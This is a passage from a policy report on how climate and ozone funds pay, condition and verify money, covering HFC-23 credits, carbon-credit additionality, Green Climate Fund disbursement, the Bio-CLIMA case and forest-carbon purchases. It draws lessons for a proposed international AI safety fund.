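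Evaluators have trouble finding out what the Green Climate Fund's projects achieved. *Becoming bigger, better, smarter* (Fiala, Puri and Mwandri, 2019), a review written for the fund's Independent Evaluation Unit, found that many project proposals had no credible plan for measuring what the project itself caused. Without baseline data or a comparison group, evaluators can report how many people a project reached, but not how many would have been worse off without it.

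### HFC-23: paying far more than the cost

The Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet part of their Kyoto Protocol targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project had kept out of the air.

Making HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, typically in amounts equal to 1.5% to 4% of the main product. HFC-23 has few uses, so factories usually vented it. The mechanism counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory earned 11.7 credits for each kilogram it burned, worth €117 at €10 a credit. According to TEAP, a consultant later estimated the running cost of destroying HFC-23 at $1.80 to $4.37 per kilogram.

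A factory that produced 3 kg of the by-product HFC-23 with every 100 kg of the refrigerant HCFC-22 could earn about €3.50 in credits for each kilogram of HCFC-22, almost twice as much as from selling the refrigerant. In *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007), the law professor Michael Wara estimated that HFC-23 credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, and that paying producers directly to destroy the gas would have cost less than €100 million.

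The mechanism's Executive Board had foreseen part of the danger and allowed only factories with at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004 to take part. It also capped the HCFC-22 output that counted toward credits at its historical level, and the HFC-23 rate at 3%. Nineteen projects qualified, and by 2010 they had received about half of all credits issued.

The caps did not remove the incentive to produce up to the limit. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider used the projects' monitoring data to show that HCFC-22 output tended to follow the amount that could earn credits. He also found that two plants had a lower rate of HFC-23 waste in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Rising demand for air conditioning could explain some of the first finding, but not the second. No customer wanted the extra HFC-23, so the credits are the most likely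 reason for making it.

A sister scheme, Joint Implementation, provided further evidence. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that Russian plants increased their waste gas output to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for producing more of it.

Governments gained from the credits too. China took 65% of the revenue from its HFC-23 projects. Under the crediting method, a law requiring factories to destroy the gas would have reduced the number of credits, because the destruction would then have happened without them. The scheme thus gave governments a reason not to regulate a hazard that was obvious and cheap to fix.

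The Board held up new HFC-23 credits in 2010 while it investigated, and in 2011 it lowered its cap on the creditable rate to 1%. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013, after their price had collapsed. China then subsidised destruction for several years. The measures China and India reported should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but Stanley and colleagues (2020) found that emissions reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. They suggested that factories had not fully carried out the reported cuts, or that some HCFC-22 production was unreported.

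The Multilateral Fund pays the agreed cost of destroying HFC-23 instead of paying for the climate benefit. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required its members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. In 2022 the Executive Committee limited funded projects to emitting 0.1 kg of HFC-23 for every 100 kg of HCFC-22 produced. A factory that generates 3 kg per 100 kg must therefore destroy about 97% of it. When the fund considers a project, it can compare the cost of destruction with the cost of closing the plant.

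TEAP's estimate for 2027 to 2029 includes only about $10 million for HFC-23 work. Mexico's reported emissions fell from 128.5 tonnes in 2021 to less than a kilogram in 2024, and Argentina's fell from 33.3 tonnes to zero, though EIA doubts such figures. China reported 938 tonnes for 2024. In July 2026 the Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot atmospheric monitoring projects, which should make national reports easier to check.

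The carbon-credit scheme destroyed a lot of HFC-23 that factories would probably have vented, so project additionality was fairly high, but the scheme paid far too much. A fund that checks only whether its money changed something would miss the overpayment.

### How many carbon credits were additional

To earn credits, a developer had to argue that its project would not have gone ahead without them. The developer could show that the project was unprofitable without the credits or faced other barriers, and that similar projects were not already common. The developer wrote the case and hired an approved auditor to check it.

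A grant that pays for something that would have happened anyway only wastes money. Selling a carbon credit for an emissions cut that would have happened anyway also raises total emissions, because the buyer uses the credit to emit another tonne.

In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, written for the European Commission, Cames and colleagues (2016) judged, for each main type of project, whether credit income could plausibly have decided the investment and whether the rules overstated the emissions savings. They concluded that 85% of the projects and 73% of the potential credits for 2013 to 2020 had a low likelihood of being both additional and correctly counted. Only 2% of the projects and 7% of the credits had a high likelihood.

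Wind farms did badly because their income from credits is so small that it will rarely decide whether a company builds one. A megawatt-hour of wind power in India might avoid roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so it earns €9 in credits at €10 each, or 45 cents at 50 cents each, against perhaps €50 from selling the electricity. A factory, on the other hand, has almost no reason to destroy HFC-23 other than the credits.

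In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (first circulated in 2021), Calel, Colmer and colleagues tested this with data on 1,350 Indian wind farms, some with carbon credits and some without. They looked for subsidised farms that were clearly more attractive to investors than farms built without credits. If a company had built on a less windy site without help, someone would very likely have built on the windier one too. By this test, at least 52% of the credits went to wind farms that would very likely have been built anyway.

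The figure is a minimum, because the test catches only the obvious cases. Some of the comparisons may be unfair, since a company could have built on a poor site for reasons missing from the data, such as a tax break or a need for its own electricity. But there are probably too few such cases to justify half the credits.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with credits and 51 studies of similar work without credits. The credited projects had issued almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits to date. The paper estimated that less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions.

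| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power and improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

Defenders of the credits cite the High-Level Panel on the CDM Policy Dialogue (2012), which credited the mechanism with mobilising more than $215 billion of investment in developing countries. That figure is the total value of the projects, so it includes those that companies would have built anyway. A better argument is that early projects trained local engineers and auditors and made later projects cheaper, effects that comparisons between individual projects can miss. Credit prices were also much higher before 2012 than in the period that Cames and colleagues assessed, so more projects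 may have depended on the credits.

The forest results are the most disputed. Several rest on comparing a protected forest with a weighted average of unprotected areas. Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that one prominent study chose poor comparison areas and used satellite data that work badly in dry forests. Some of them worked for a company that sells forest maps to such projects, but the criticism of the data is reasonable. Even so, none of these objections comes close to showing that most credits were additional.

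### "New and additional" compared with what?

Financial additionality has a similar problem. The climate convention asked rich countries for "new and additional" money, and they repeated the phrase in Copenhagen in 2009 when they promised close to $30 billion for 2010 to 2012. But they have never agreed on a baseline for measuring what counts as additional.

Suppose a country gave $10 billion in aid in 2009 and $12 billion in 2020, and labelled $3 billion of the 2020 aid as climate money. If every labelled dollar counts as additional, the country gave $3 billion in additional aid. If only the increase since 2009 counts, it gave $2 billion. If only aid above the UN target of 0.7% of national income counts, and that target is $14 billion for this country, it gave none.

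In *Seeing Double* (2023), the aid charity CARE applied two of these baselines to public climate finance from 2011 to 2020. Only about 7% was additional to the 0.7% target, and a little under half was additional to the 2009 level of aid. In *New and additional to what?*, Stadelmann, Roberts and Michaelowa (2011) preferred to count only money from entirely new sources, or money above a projection of aid fixed in advance, because a government can't easily adjust these baselines later. Contributors have had little reason to adopt either, since the present ambiguity lets each report that it has kept its promise.

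The labels are unreliable too. Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022) trained a language model to classify the descriptions of 2.7 million aid projects. Their total for bilateral climate finance was 64% below the official one. Part of the gap may come from short or vague descriptions, but governments also choose their own labels and benefit from generous ones.

The Montreal Protocol also requires contributions to its fund to be additional to other transfers, but it doesn't name a baseline. Each contributing government is assessed a share, so it is at least obvious when one pays less than it owes. A government can meet up to 20% of its share through its own bilateral projects, and for that part it is easier to relabel existing aid as a new contribution.

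Recipients can divert money as well. If a donor pays for clinics, the finance ministry may spend less of its own money on health. Lu and colleagues (2010) estimated in *The Lancet* that each dollar of health aid to governments was associated with a cut of $0.43 to $1.14 in the governments' own health spending. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) found that the effect disappeared once they removed outliers and conflicting data. The size of the diversion is uncertain, but a grant can pay for a clinic and still leave total health spending almost unchanged.

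### Additionality without tonnes

An AI fund could copy some of these rules by publishing a price ceiling for each kind of safeguard and refusing to pay for anything a government had already budgeted for. But the Multilateral Fund starts from a measured quantity of gas, and no comparable quantity exists for AI safety. For example, two countries might each set up an office to record AI incidents, and one of those offices might never open a case.

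Many governments will also adopt safeguards on their own, because voters want them or because a trading partner requires them. If a fund pays $2 million each for ten incident offices, and six of the governments would have opened one without help, it has spent $20 million on four additional offices, or $5 million each. If the money led some of the six to open in 2028 instead of 2032, the fund has also bought four extra years of reporting from each of them, which could be worth having. Nobody would know which six they were, and every government would have good reason to claim that it would not open an office without the money.

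A strict test that denies funding for any safeguard the law already requires could lead a government to delay the law until the grant arrives, much as carbon credits gave governments a reason not to regulate HFC-23. Paying by the amount of danger removed is also risky, because a ministry that earned money for each unsafe system it withdrew would have less reason to stop unsafe systems from entering use. Paying the documented cost of the safeguard avoids that incentive, though the fund will still pay for some safeguards that governments would have adopted anyway.

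## How much money arrived, and how fast

Knowing the exact cost of a safeguard changes nothing if the money to pay for it never arrives. Money can stall at any of four steps. Contributors pledge it and then pay it in, the fund approves grants from it, and an agency disburses them. Donor Tracker's *Multilateral Funding Tracker* describes a pledge as a political commitment, often non-binding and spread over several years.

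### Promised, approved and paid

The table compares the Multilateral Fund with the Green Climate Fund, which has the most money of the later climate funds, and with the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, which is the newest.

| | Multilateral Fund | Green Climate Fund | Loss and Damage fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | $5.21 billion in new contributions for 1991–2026 | About $33 billion in three rounds (December 2023) | About $770 million (mid-2025) |
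| Paid in | $5.06 billion, including interest (May 2025) | At most $8.3 billion of the first round's $10.3 billion (2019) | Roughly half (late 2025) |
| Approved | $4.38 billion (December 2025) | $13.5 billion (December 2023) | Nothing (November 2025) |
| Disbursed | $3.80 billion (December 2023) | About $4 billion (December 2023) | Nothing (November 2025) |
| Approval to first payment | Roughly a year for factory projects | Often more than a year | No payments yet |

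The first figure for the Multilateral Fund is the sum of the budgets TEAP listed in May 2026, and the total approved comes from the same source. The income and disbursement figures come from UNEP's 2025 report. The figures in the other two columns are rounded from the funds' announcements.

At the end of 2023 the Multilateral Fund had disbursed more than 90% of the money it had approved, and the Green Climate Fund about 30%. Some of this gap exists because the Multilateral Fund is older and finished paying for most of its projects years ago. More of it comes from how the two funds count approvals. The Green Climate Fund counts a whole project as approved when its Board agrees to it. The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee approves a national plan "in principle" and counts each tranche only when it releases the money. Suppose each fund agrees to pay a country $30 million in six equal parts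 and then pays the first. The Green Climate Fund would have disbursed 17% of what it approved and the Multilateral Fund 100%, although the country would have received $5 million from each.

The Multilateral Fund's newest work, on HFCs, has also achieved little so far. By May 2025 the Committee had approved projects to remove 12,180 tonnes of yearly HFC use, and countries had removed 895 tonnes. The national HFC plans accounted for 11,058 of the tonnes approved and 3 of the tonnes removed. Most developing countries do not have to make their first 10% cut until 2029, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. For ozone-depleting substances, where most of the work is over, the projects have removed 498,605 ODP tonnes, slightly more than the 488,766 planned.

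### Where the time goes

The Green Climate Fund and the Adaptation Fund pay only through accredited organisations, whose accounts, safeguards and ability to manage projects they have checked. Accreditation at the Green Climate Fund has often taken two years or more. Large development banks and UN agencies can spread that effort over dozens of projects, but a ministry in a small country may go through it for just one. The Multilateral Fund avoids this problem by working mainly through the same four agencies.

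The Global Environment Facility approves projects in two steps. Its Council approves an outline, and the agency then has up to 18 months to finish the design before the Facility's chief executive endorses it. The agency can sign an agreement with the government only after that endorsement. Projects at the Climate Investment Funds also need two approvals, because a development bank has to take each one through its own board after the funds' committee has agreed to pay. If the money is a loan, the recipient's parliament may also have to ratify it.

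Co-financing can delay projects because other funders may be late. By the end of 2023, the Green Climate Fund had approved $13.5 billion for projects worth $51.9 billion, so other funders were to provide about $2.80 for each dollar from the fund. If one of them drops out, the agency may have to redesign the project or wait.

A coastal project in Tuvalu, a Pacific country of low coral islands, moved at the ordinary pace. In 2016 the UN Development Programme asked the Green Climate Fund to help protect Tuvalu's coast against storm waves. The fund's Board approved $36 million on 30 June, and the government promised a further $2.9 million. The fund could not pay until it and the UN Development Programme had concluded a legal agreement and met its conditions, which took until 2017. Tuvalu launched the project on 30 August 2017, 14 months after the approval. The contractors finished the largest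 piece of new land, about seven hectares in the capital, at the end of 2023.

The Multilateral Fund has a standard agreement, and its treasurer can pass money to the agencies soon after a Committee meeting. Most of the delay comes later, in the recipient countries. An agency has to sign contracts, order equipment and find trained people, and the national ozone office that coordinates this work may have only two or three staff. The Committee has asked agencies to report which countries have gone three years without requesting renewal of the grant that pays for this office. According to UNEP, in May 2025 it also told agencies to update the offices at least quarterly on progress, including disbursements. Governments presumably had trouble finding out how much an agency had spent in their country.

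Money can also be counted as "disbursed" before any factory receives it. In China, agencies pass money to an office of the environment ministry, which then pays the factories. The Committee has set principles for handling these transfers and in December 2024 asked agencies to apply them to five Chinese plans on a trial basis.

### Assessed shares and voluntary pledges

The Multilateral Fund cannot force a government to pay its assessed share, but most of the money arrives. By May 2023 contributors had provided $4.4 billion, or 94% of the total agreed through the end of that year, according to *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues, 2023).

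Russia's arrears were among the reasons the Global Environment Facility postponed some of its grants in the 1990s.

The amounts were also steady. Governments agreed on between $400 million and $526 million in new money in each of the eleven rounds from 1994 to 2026. Inflation reduced the value of these sums, and Dreyfus and colleagues estimate that the $455 million from the 1994 round was worth close to $1 billion in 2023 prices.

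| Period | New contributions | Carry-over and interest | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | $455 million | $55 million | $510 million |
| 2009–2011 | $400 million | $90 million | $490 million |
| 2018–2020 | $500 million | $40 million | $540 million |
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $525.6 million | $439.4 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

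The replenishment in the last row breaks the pattern. Governments agreed on it in Kigali in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat reported. New contributions fell by almost a third and are the lowest of any replenishment. TEAP had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the budget covers 41% to 57% of it.

The shortfall is probably smaller than it looks. Carrying $335 million forward implies that the fund will use only about $630 million of its $965 million budget for 2024 to 2026. That $630 million is less than the new total. TEAP also assumed that the 19 developing countries that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment would all do so by 2029, and its estimate includes cutting consumption that may never have existed. The Secretariat calls the new package adequate.

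EIA had argued in December 2025 that underspending was a missed opportunity and that the Committee should fund more ambitious cuts. But the fund already held hundreds of millions of dollars that countries were not ready to use, which gave contributors a reason to ask for less new money. If the HFC plans speed up before 2029, the money could run short just as the limits tighten.

Exchange rates add a smaller uncertainty. Contributors can pay the Multilateral Fund in their own currency at a rate fixed before the period starts. If that rate is $1.08 per euro, a government that owes $10 million can pay €9.26 million. If the euro has fallen to $1.00 when the government pays, the fund receives $9.26 million and the government has paid in full.

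The later climate funds depend on what each government chooses to offer. The Adaptation Fund was meant to be an exception, with income from a 2% levy on the credits from most Clean Development Mechanism projects. The levy raised about $200 million, but very little after credit prices collapsed. The fund now asks for voluntary pledges every year, with a recent target of $300 million. Governments offered a record $356 million in 2021 and less than half as much in 2025. Guterres has suggested that technology platforms donate a small share of their transactions to the AI fund. That income would also vary with the platforms' business, and the companies could stop giving.

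Voluntary money can work well for a single purpose. A group of contributors gave the Multilateral Fund extra money for early HFC work, which paid for six factory projects, none of which depended on a second voluntary round. According to EIA, five of the factories switched to gases that hardly warm the climate and improved energy efficiency by more than 10%. The sixth, at a Chinese refrigerator maker, had higher costs and trouble with its replacement foam gas.

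### The United States

The United States' record with the Green Climate Fund shows how quickly a voluntary pledge can disappear. In 2014 it promised the fund $3 billion. President Obama's administration paid $1 billion, and President Trump refused to pay the rest. President Biden's administration paid another $1 billion in 2023 and promised $3 billion more. Early in 2025 Trump cancelled the outstanding $4 billion, about an eighth of all that governments had ever pledged to the fund. In January 2026 the United States left the fund and gave up its seat on the Board.

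The United States had already left the Board of the Loss and Damage fund in March 2025. The administration's 2026 budget request proposed ending about $275 million in contributions to the Global Environment Facility and the Climate Investment Funds. The United States first pledged money to the Adaptation Fund only in 2021, and another pledge is unlikely because Trump cancelled the country's international climate finance plan in January 2025.

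The Multilateral Fund has fared better. The United States sat on its Executive Committee in 2024 and 2025, according to UNEP's membership lists, and Trump's January 2026 order to leave 66 international bodies did not include the Montreal Protocol. The treaty also has supporters in American industry, which sells the substitute gases. But Congress approves the contribution each year, so the agreement in Kigali does not guarantee that the American share of the $360 million will arrive.

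An assessed scale of contributions might not keep the United States in an AI fund, but the other contributors would at least know how large a gap they had to fill if it left. With voluntary pledges, each government can wait to see what the others offer.

### What late money does to a condition

The earlier formula for compliance leverage takes it for granted that a country that complies will receive its money on time. In practice the money may come late or not at all. Let *r* be the chance that the fund pays a country that has kept its conditions, *t* the delay in years, and *d* the rate at which the government discounts later money. The expected loss from a breach is then

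**p × q × r × M ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ**

Suppose the ministry would gain $6 million by skipping tests and has $20 million still to come from a strict fund. The fund has a 0.9 chance of detecting a breach and a 0.9 chance of acting on it. Suppose also that the ministry discounts at 10% a year, which is not high for a government that borrows at high interest or a minister who may soon leave office.

| How the fund pays countries that comply | Expected loss from a breach |
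|---|---|
| Always, and on time | $16.2 million |
| Always, but three years late | $12.2 million |
| Three years late, with a chance of 0.6 | $7.3 million |
| Three years late, with a chance of 0.4 | $4.9 million |

In the last row, the ministry gains by skipping the tests, even though the inspectors are as good and the fund is as strict as in the first row. Unreliable payment does more damage here than delay, because a country loses little by not complying if the fund often fails to pay countries that do.

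Delay also makes a penalty harder to recognise. If a fund regularly pays a year late because of paperwork, a government whose payment has stopped cannot easily tell whether it is being punished, and neither can its neighbours. The Multilateral Fund has this problem to some extent, since close to half of its tranches missed the meeting at which they were due in the records for 2009 and 2010. But its agreements state the limit, the date and the penalty, so a country can at least work out whether it is in breach.

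Money that a fund has not yet paid can matter more than a formal finding of breach. The members of the Protocol never declared China in breach over the illegal CFC-11, but Dreyfus and colleagues report that the Executive Committee penalized China by cutting its agreed funding by $252.7 million. That is almost as much as China's entire first HCFC agreement. The CFC grants had ended years before, so the Committee could do this only because it had promised China large sums for later work and had not yet paid them.

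The cut also reduced what contributors had to pay. Dreyfus and colleagues say $246 million was left over from 2018 to 2020 because of the revised agreement with China and pandemic delays, and governments counted that sum towards the 2024 to 2026 budget. Contributors on the Committee therefore have a financial reason to be strict, whereas the aid official who withholds money loses next year's budget. The seven developing-country members have the opposite interest, which gives some protection against contributors using conditions to save money.

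A threat to withhold money also fails when the recipient no longer wants it. In May 2025 the Committee considered a request from Nicaragua to cancel its ongoing projects. The Committee asked UNIDO for clarification and told the fund's secretariat to follow up with the government.

A fund can also fail to meet its own commitments. The Montreal Protocol states that developing countries' ability to meet their limits will depend on effective financial cooperation. A country that exceeds its HFC limit in 2029 after waiting years for its grant could cite that clause, and the Implementation Committee would find it hard to recommend a harsh response. An AI fund that accepted voluntary pledges but imposed binding conditions would be open to the same defence from the start.

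### Whether faster payment means better results

Payment speed can be a misleading measure of a fund's performance, because an agency can disburse quickly by approving weak projects, paying before it has checked anything, or choosing countries that already have good administrators. China received 73% of its first HCFC grant before anyone could check its consumption against a limit, which left the fund with little leverage.

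Research on development projects gives the objection some support. In *Assessing the impact of World Bank preparation on project outcomes* (2015), Christopher Kilby found that World Bank projects with longer preparation tended to have better results. But most preparation happens before approval, so this finding does not justify making a country wait for money after a fund has approved its well-designed project.

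MOPAN's assessment of the Multilateral Fund also suggests that slow programmes can succeed. It found that developing countries had met, or were on track to meet, the vast majority of their targets despite the delays. The treaty's long timetable helps to explain this, since a country can still have several years to comply after receiving a grant a year late. MOPAN criticised the fund's evaluations for presenting findings without explaining them, so they provide little evidence on whether faster payment would have brought earlier cuts.

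Some funding delays probably do harm. Kazakhstan's ozone office was waiting for money during part of the period when the country exceeded its HCFC limit. The breaches began before the funding gap, so the gap cannot have caused all of them, but an office without a budget was poorly placed to stop them. Such gaps do more harm to work that depends on permanent staff than to the purchase of a machine.

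An AI fund would mostly pay for staff, training and computing power. Trained people may leave during a gap in funding, and computing equipment loses value while a government waits to buy it. Guterres expects the fund to move countries up a tier in two to four years, and a wait like Tuvalu's 14 months would take up 29% to 58% of that time. The share of countries that passed a check and received their money by the agreed date would be a better measure than total disbursement. A fund could take as long as it needed over the design and still score well, and paying a country that had failed the check would not raise its score.

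## The conditions later climate funds attach

Before the Multilateral Fund pays a tranche, it compares a country's consumption with a limit that the country accepted by treaty. The later climate funds have no such limit to check. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country must set a climate target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years. But each government chooses its own figure, and a country that misses it has not broken the treaty. An expert committee steps in when a country fails to submit a target or report, and the agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

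The later climate funds set conditions on how recipients spend the funds' money, but not on the rest of a country's economy. If a government promised to hold its emissions to 50 million tonnes in 2030 and emitted 60 million, no climate fund would withhold money for that. The same government could lose a grant because nobody had properly consulted the villages near a project.

### No penalty for a missed target

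The Green Climate Fund's governing instrument dates from 2011, four years before the Paris Agreement. It requires the Board to adopt safeguards, measure results and set up a complaint body, but it sets no penalty for a country whose emissions rise. Every developing country in the UN climate convention is eligible for money, according to *Green Climate Fund*, a profile by the research project Climate Funds Update.

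The Board's later policies have not changed this. It assesses proposals against six criteria, one of which is how well a project fits the country's own policies and climate strategy. A good fit helps a project's chances, but a missed national target does not disqualify the project.

At the national level, the recipient country has the firmest control. When governments launched the Green Climate Fund, they asked its Board for a "no-objection procedure", according to *Launching the Green Climate Fund* from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention. Under the fund's *Accreditation master agreement template* (2021), the Board does not consider a project until the host country's designated authority has confirmed in a letter that it does not object.

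Climate funds have good reasons not to penalise missed targets. If money depended on meeting targets, governments would set easy ones. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem because its members negotiated the limits together and applied them to whole groups of countries. Many developing countries also made part of their Paris targets conditional on foreign money, so a fund that withheld payment would give them a reason to miss the next target too. Without penalties, however, a fund can pay for many good projects in a country whose total emissions keep rising.

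### Conditions on the agencies

Most of the Green Climate Fund's conditions apply to the organisations it accredits to run its projects, called accredited entities. There were 158 of them by early 2026, but fewer than half had won approval for a project, according to Climate Funds Update (2026).

Besides sound accounts, an applicant needs a gender policy and environmental and social safeguards, which are procedures for identifying in advance whom a project could harm and preventing that harm. In 2014 the fund adopted the safeguards of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, as a temporary measure, and it was still using them in early 2026. The Climate Investment Funds rely mainly on the development banks' own rules.

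Until recently, accreditation at the Green Climate Fund lasted five years, and at renewal the fund considered whether an entity had moved its whole portfolio away from fossil fuels. This condition was unusually broad because it covered projects the fund had not paid for. In 2021 some Board members from developed countries thought one entity from a developing country had not shown enough progress. The Board held up its renewal until the following year, when the entity strengthened its commitments. The condition gave the fund some influence over money that was not its own, but it was not always demanding, and in other cases the Board accepted the existence of a net-zero plan as evidence.

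That influence has ended. In 2023 the Board extended all accreditations by up to three years, and new rules abolished renewal from 31 October 2025. Entities now only have to report every five years on how they contribute to the fund's mission. To speed up accreditation, the fund now screens applicants against a smaller set of standards, checks the rest when they propose a project, and promises a decision within nine months. Moving checks to the project stage is reasonable because applicants then have funding for a specific project to lose. The GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Accreditation Matters* (2025), a statement by civil society and indigenous groups that follow the Board, called the reforms "underdeveloped" and said the rules on monitoring lacked detail.

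### Reporting, suspension and cancellation

Once a project starts, the entity reports on it every year and arranges evaluations midway and at the end. The Secretariat, the fund's permanent staff, can add spot checks and site visits. If it finds a problem, it flags the project as a risk and agrees on a repair plan with a deadline, which the Green Climate Fund's *Monitoring and accountability framework for accredited entities* calls a "cure period". If the problem remains, the fund can suspend payments or reclaim money already paid. Unlike the Multilateral Fund's penalty clause, the framework sets no fixed amount for a given breach, so an entity can't know beforehand what it would lose.

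The accredited entity itself supplies most of the information. Under the original framework, it was expected to involve local communities in monitoring at every stage. According to Climate Funds Update, the framework that the Board adopted in July 2025 only encourages this "where applicable" and has entities report on their own compliance less often. The Green Climate Fund's transition rules keep projects that the Board approved up to its March 2026 meeting under the old monitoring requirements. The Green Climate Fund's *Updated monitoring and accountability framework for accredited entities* (2025) still provides for remedial measures.

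The fund still has a lot of money it could withhold. At the end of 2025, it had yet to pay about $9 billion for projects already under way, partly because it disburses slowly. Under the standard agreement, it also cannot pay an entity anything until the entity has met the conditions the Board attached to its accreditation and to the project.

The Board has had a policy on changing and cancelling projects since 2019. Entities asked for 36 changes to approved projects in 2021 and 115 in 2023. In early 2026 the Secretariat listed 16 projects that might need major restructuring or cancellation. The pandemic and inflation caused most of the earlier requests, so the totals are poor evidence of how strictly the fund treats a breach, and a project in Nicaragua is better evidence.

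### Bio-CLIMA in Nicaragua

On 13 November 2020 the Green Climate Fund's Board approved Bio-CLIMA, a $116.6 million project to slow deforestation in and around two forest reserves in Nicaragua. The fund would provide $64.1 million. The Central American Bank for Economic Integration, the accredited entity, would lend $44.3 million, and the Global Environment Facility would give the rest. Nicaragua's government would carry out the work in a region that is home to most of the country's indigenous people, where settlers had been taking land by force. The Board therefore required the bank to meet conditions on obtaining the communities' consent and appointing an independent monitor before any money could go out.

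In June 2021 people from the area complained to the Independent Redress Mechanism, the fund's complaint body. They argued that nobody had consulted them properly and that the project would lead to more attacks by armed settlers. The complaint body kept their names secret because of the risk of retaliation, and tried for six months to arrange a dialogue but failed. It then began an investigation, in which its team held 19 meetings with the complainants and other indigenous witnesses and visited Nicaragua in June 2022.

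The Independent Redress Mechanism's *Compliance Review Report* (2022) found that the project broke the fund's policies on all three issues it examined. The planners had postponed a conflict analysis and a human rights review that were due during the design, had not adequately consulted the indigenous communities, and had not assessed the project's cohabitation agreements, which would have given benefits to some settlers on indigenous land. The investigators recommended a redesign that included both studies, a proper consultation, and a monitor approved by the Secretariat.

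The complaint body can only make recommendations. The Board considered the case at three meetings and, in July 2023, affirmed the Secretariat's right to use its powers under the contract if the bank did not fix the breaches. It also told the Secretariat to keep its review of the project's monitoring plan on hold until the bank did so, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Consideration of Independent Redress Mechanism compliance report C-0006*. The bank did not satisfy the Secretariat, and in March 2024, 32 months after the complaint, the fund announced that it had ended the agreement. The fund had paid nothing, according to its *Update on FP146* (2024). In *Communities in Nicaragua win Green Climate Fund withdrawal from project*, the environmental law group AIDA, which supported the complainants, described the decision as the first of its kind in the fund's history.

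In the formula for compliance leverage, *M* was the fund's whole contribution of $64.1 million, and people on the ground detected the breach before the project could cause any harm. But the threat of losing that money did not produce a better project. The bank also had more at stake than this project, since by early 2026 it had $461 million in approved funding, the most of any regional or national entity. A condition on an agency works only as far as the agency can influence the government it works with, and perhaps the bank could not make the Nicaraguan government hold the consultations.

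The complaint body's findings still do not lead automatically to action. In March 2026 another of the body's compliance reports was on the Board's agenda, and the co-chairs had to form a small group to seek consensus, according to GCFWatch's *Day 2 of the 44th GCF Board Meeting* (2026).

### How a forest-carbon purchase works

A fund can also pay only for what a recipient achieves and set few conditions on how it works. Forests are the main example. Clearing a forest releases carbon dioxide, so a fund can pay a country for each tonne it avoids emitting by clearing less than expected.

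The World Bank's *General Conditions Applicable to ERPA Framework Agreements and ERPA Phase Agreements* (2021), where ERPA stands for emission reductions purchase agreement, are a standard contract for such purchases. The two sides first agree on a baseline, in tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for a defined area. The country then measures its emissions, and an independent reviewer, usually hired by the World Bank, verifies the figures. The reduction is the baseline minus the verified emissions.

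Part of the reduction goes into a reserve called a buffer, and the country receives no money for that part. The country then transfers the remaining tonnes and receives its payment. If a fire later destroys some of the protected forest, the buffer's manager cancels enough tonnes from the reserve to match the loss, so the buyer keeps the reductions it paid for.

Suppose the baseline is 10 million tonnes a year, and over two years the country emits 8.5 million and 7.5 million. It has emitted 4 million tonnes less than expected. If 20% goes into the buffer, it can sell 3.2 million tonnes, which at $5 a tonne earns it $16 million.

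Each country's agreement sets the price, but $5 a tonne is common. In 2021 the World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, a related programme, paid Mozambique $6.4 million for 1.28 million tonnes of emission reductions.

The baseline matters as much as the price. If the country in the example would have emitted only 9 million tonnes a year without the programme, the true reduction is 2 million tonnes, and half of the $16 million paid for reductions that would have happened anyway. Carbon credits have the same problem. The World Bank's contract addresses this by updating the baseline before each new phase.

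The contract also requires the country to follow its safeguard plans and share a significant part of the money with local people. Failing to do either is a default, as is delivering too few tonnes.

The Green Climate Fund also pays for past results. By the end of 2025 it had approved $652.6 million for eleven such projects, about 3% of its total. One of the first, in February 2019, gave Brazil $96.5 million for keeping deforestation low in 2014 and 2015. By then deforestation was rising again, and later that year the country's main arrangement for such payments broke down.

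### Norway and the Amazon Fund

Brazil set up the Amazon Fund in 2008 to collect donations in return for lower deforestation. BNDES, the state development bank, manages the money and spends it on projects in the Amazon. Norway promised up to $1 billion and provided more than 90% of the money in the first ten years. Germany and the oil company Petrobras gave smaller sums.

The first baseline was the average area cleared each year from 1996 to 2005, about 19,600 square kilometres. Brazil counted each hectare saved as 100 tonnes of carbon, or 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and valued the carbon dioxide at $5 a tonne, or about $1,800 a hectare. In 2009, when clearing fell to about 7,500 square kilometres, the formula gave roughly $2.2 billion for the year. This was a ceiling on what the fund could raise. Norway decided how much to give, and all donors together gave about $1.2 billion in ten years.

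Brazil recalculated its deforestation baseline every five years from the most recent decade. By 2016 the baseline had fallen to about 8,100 square kilometres, so clearing 6,900 square kilometres, as Brazil did in 2017, counted as a saving of 1,200 instead of the 12,700 it would have been under the original baseline. Recalculating stops a country from collecting money forever for one old improvement, but it also reduces what the country can earn as it improves.

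| Year to July | Area cleared in the Brazilian Amazon (km²) | What happened to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,800 | Not yet set up |
| 2008 | 12,900 | Brazil created it that August |
| 2012 | 4,600 | Norway was paying for results |
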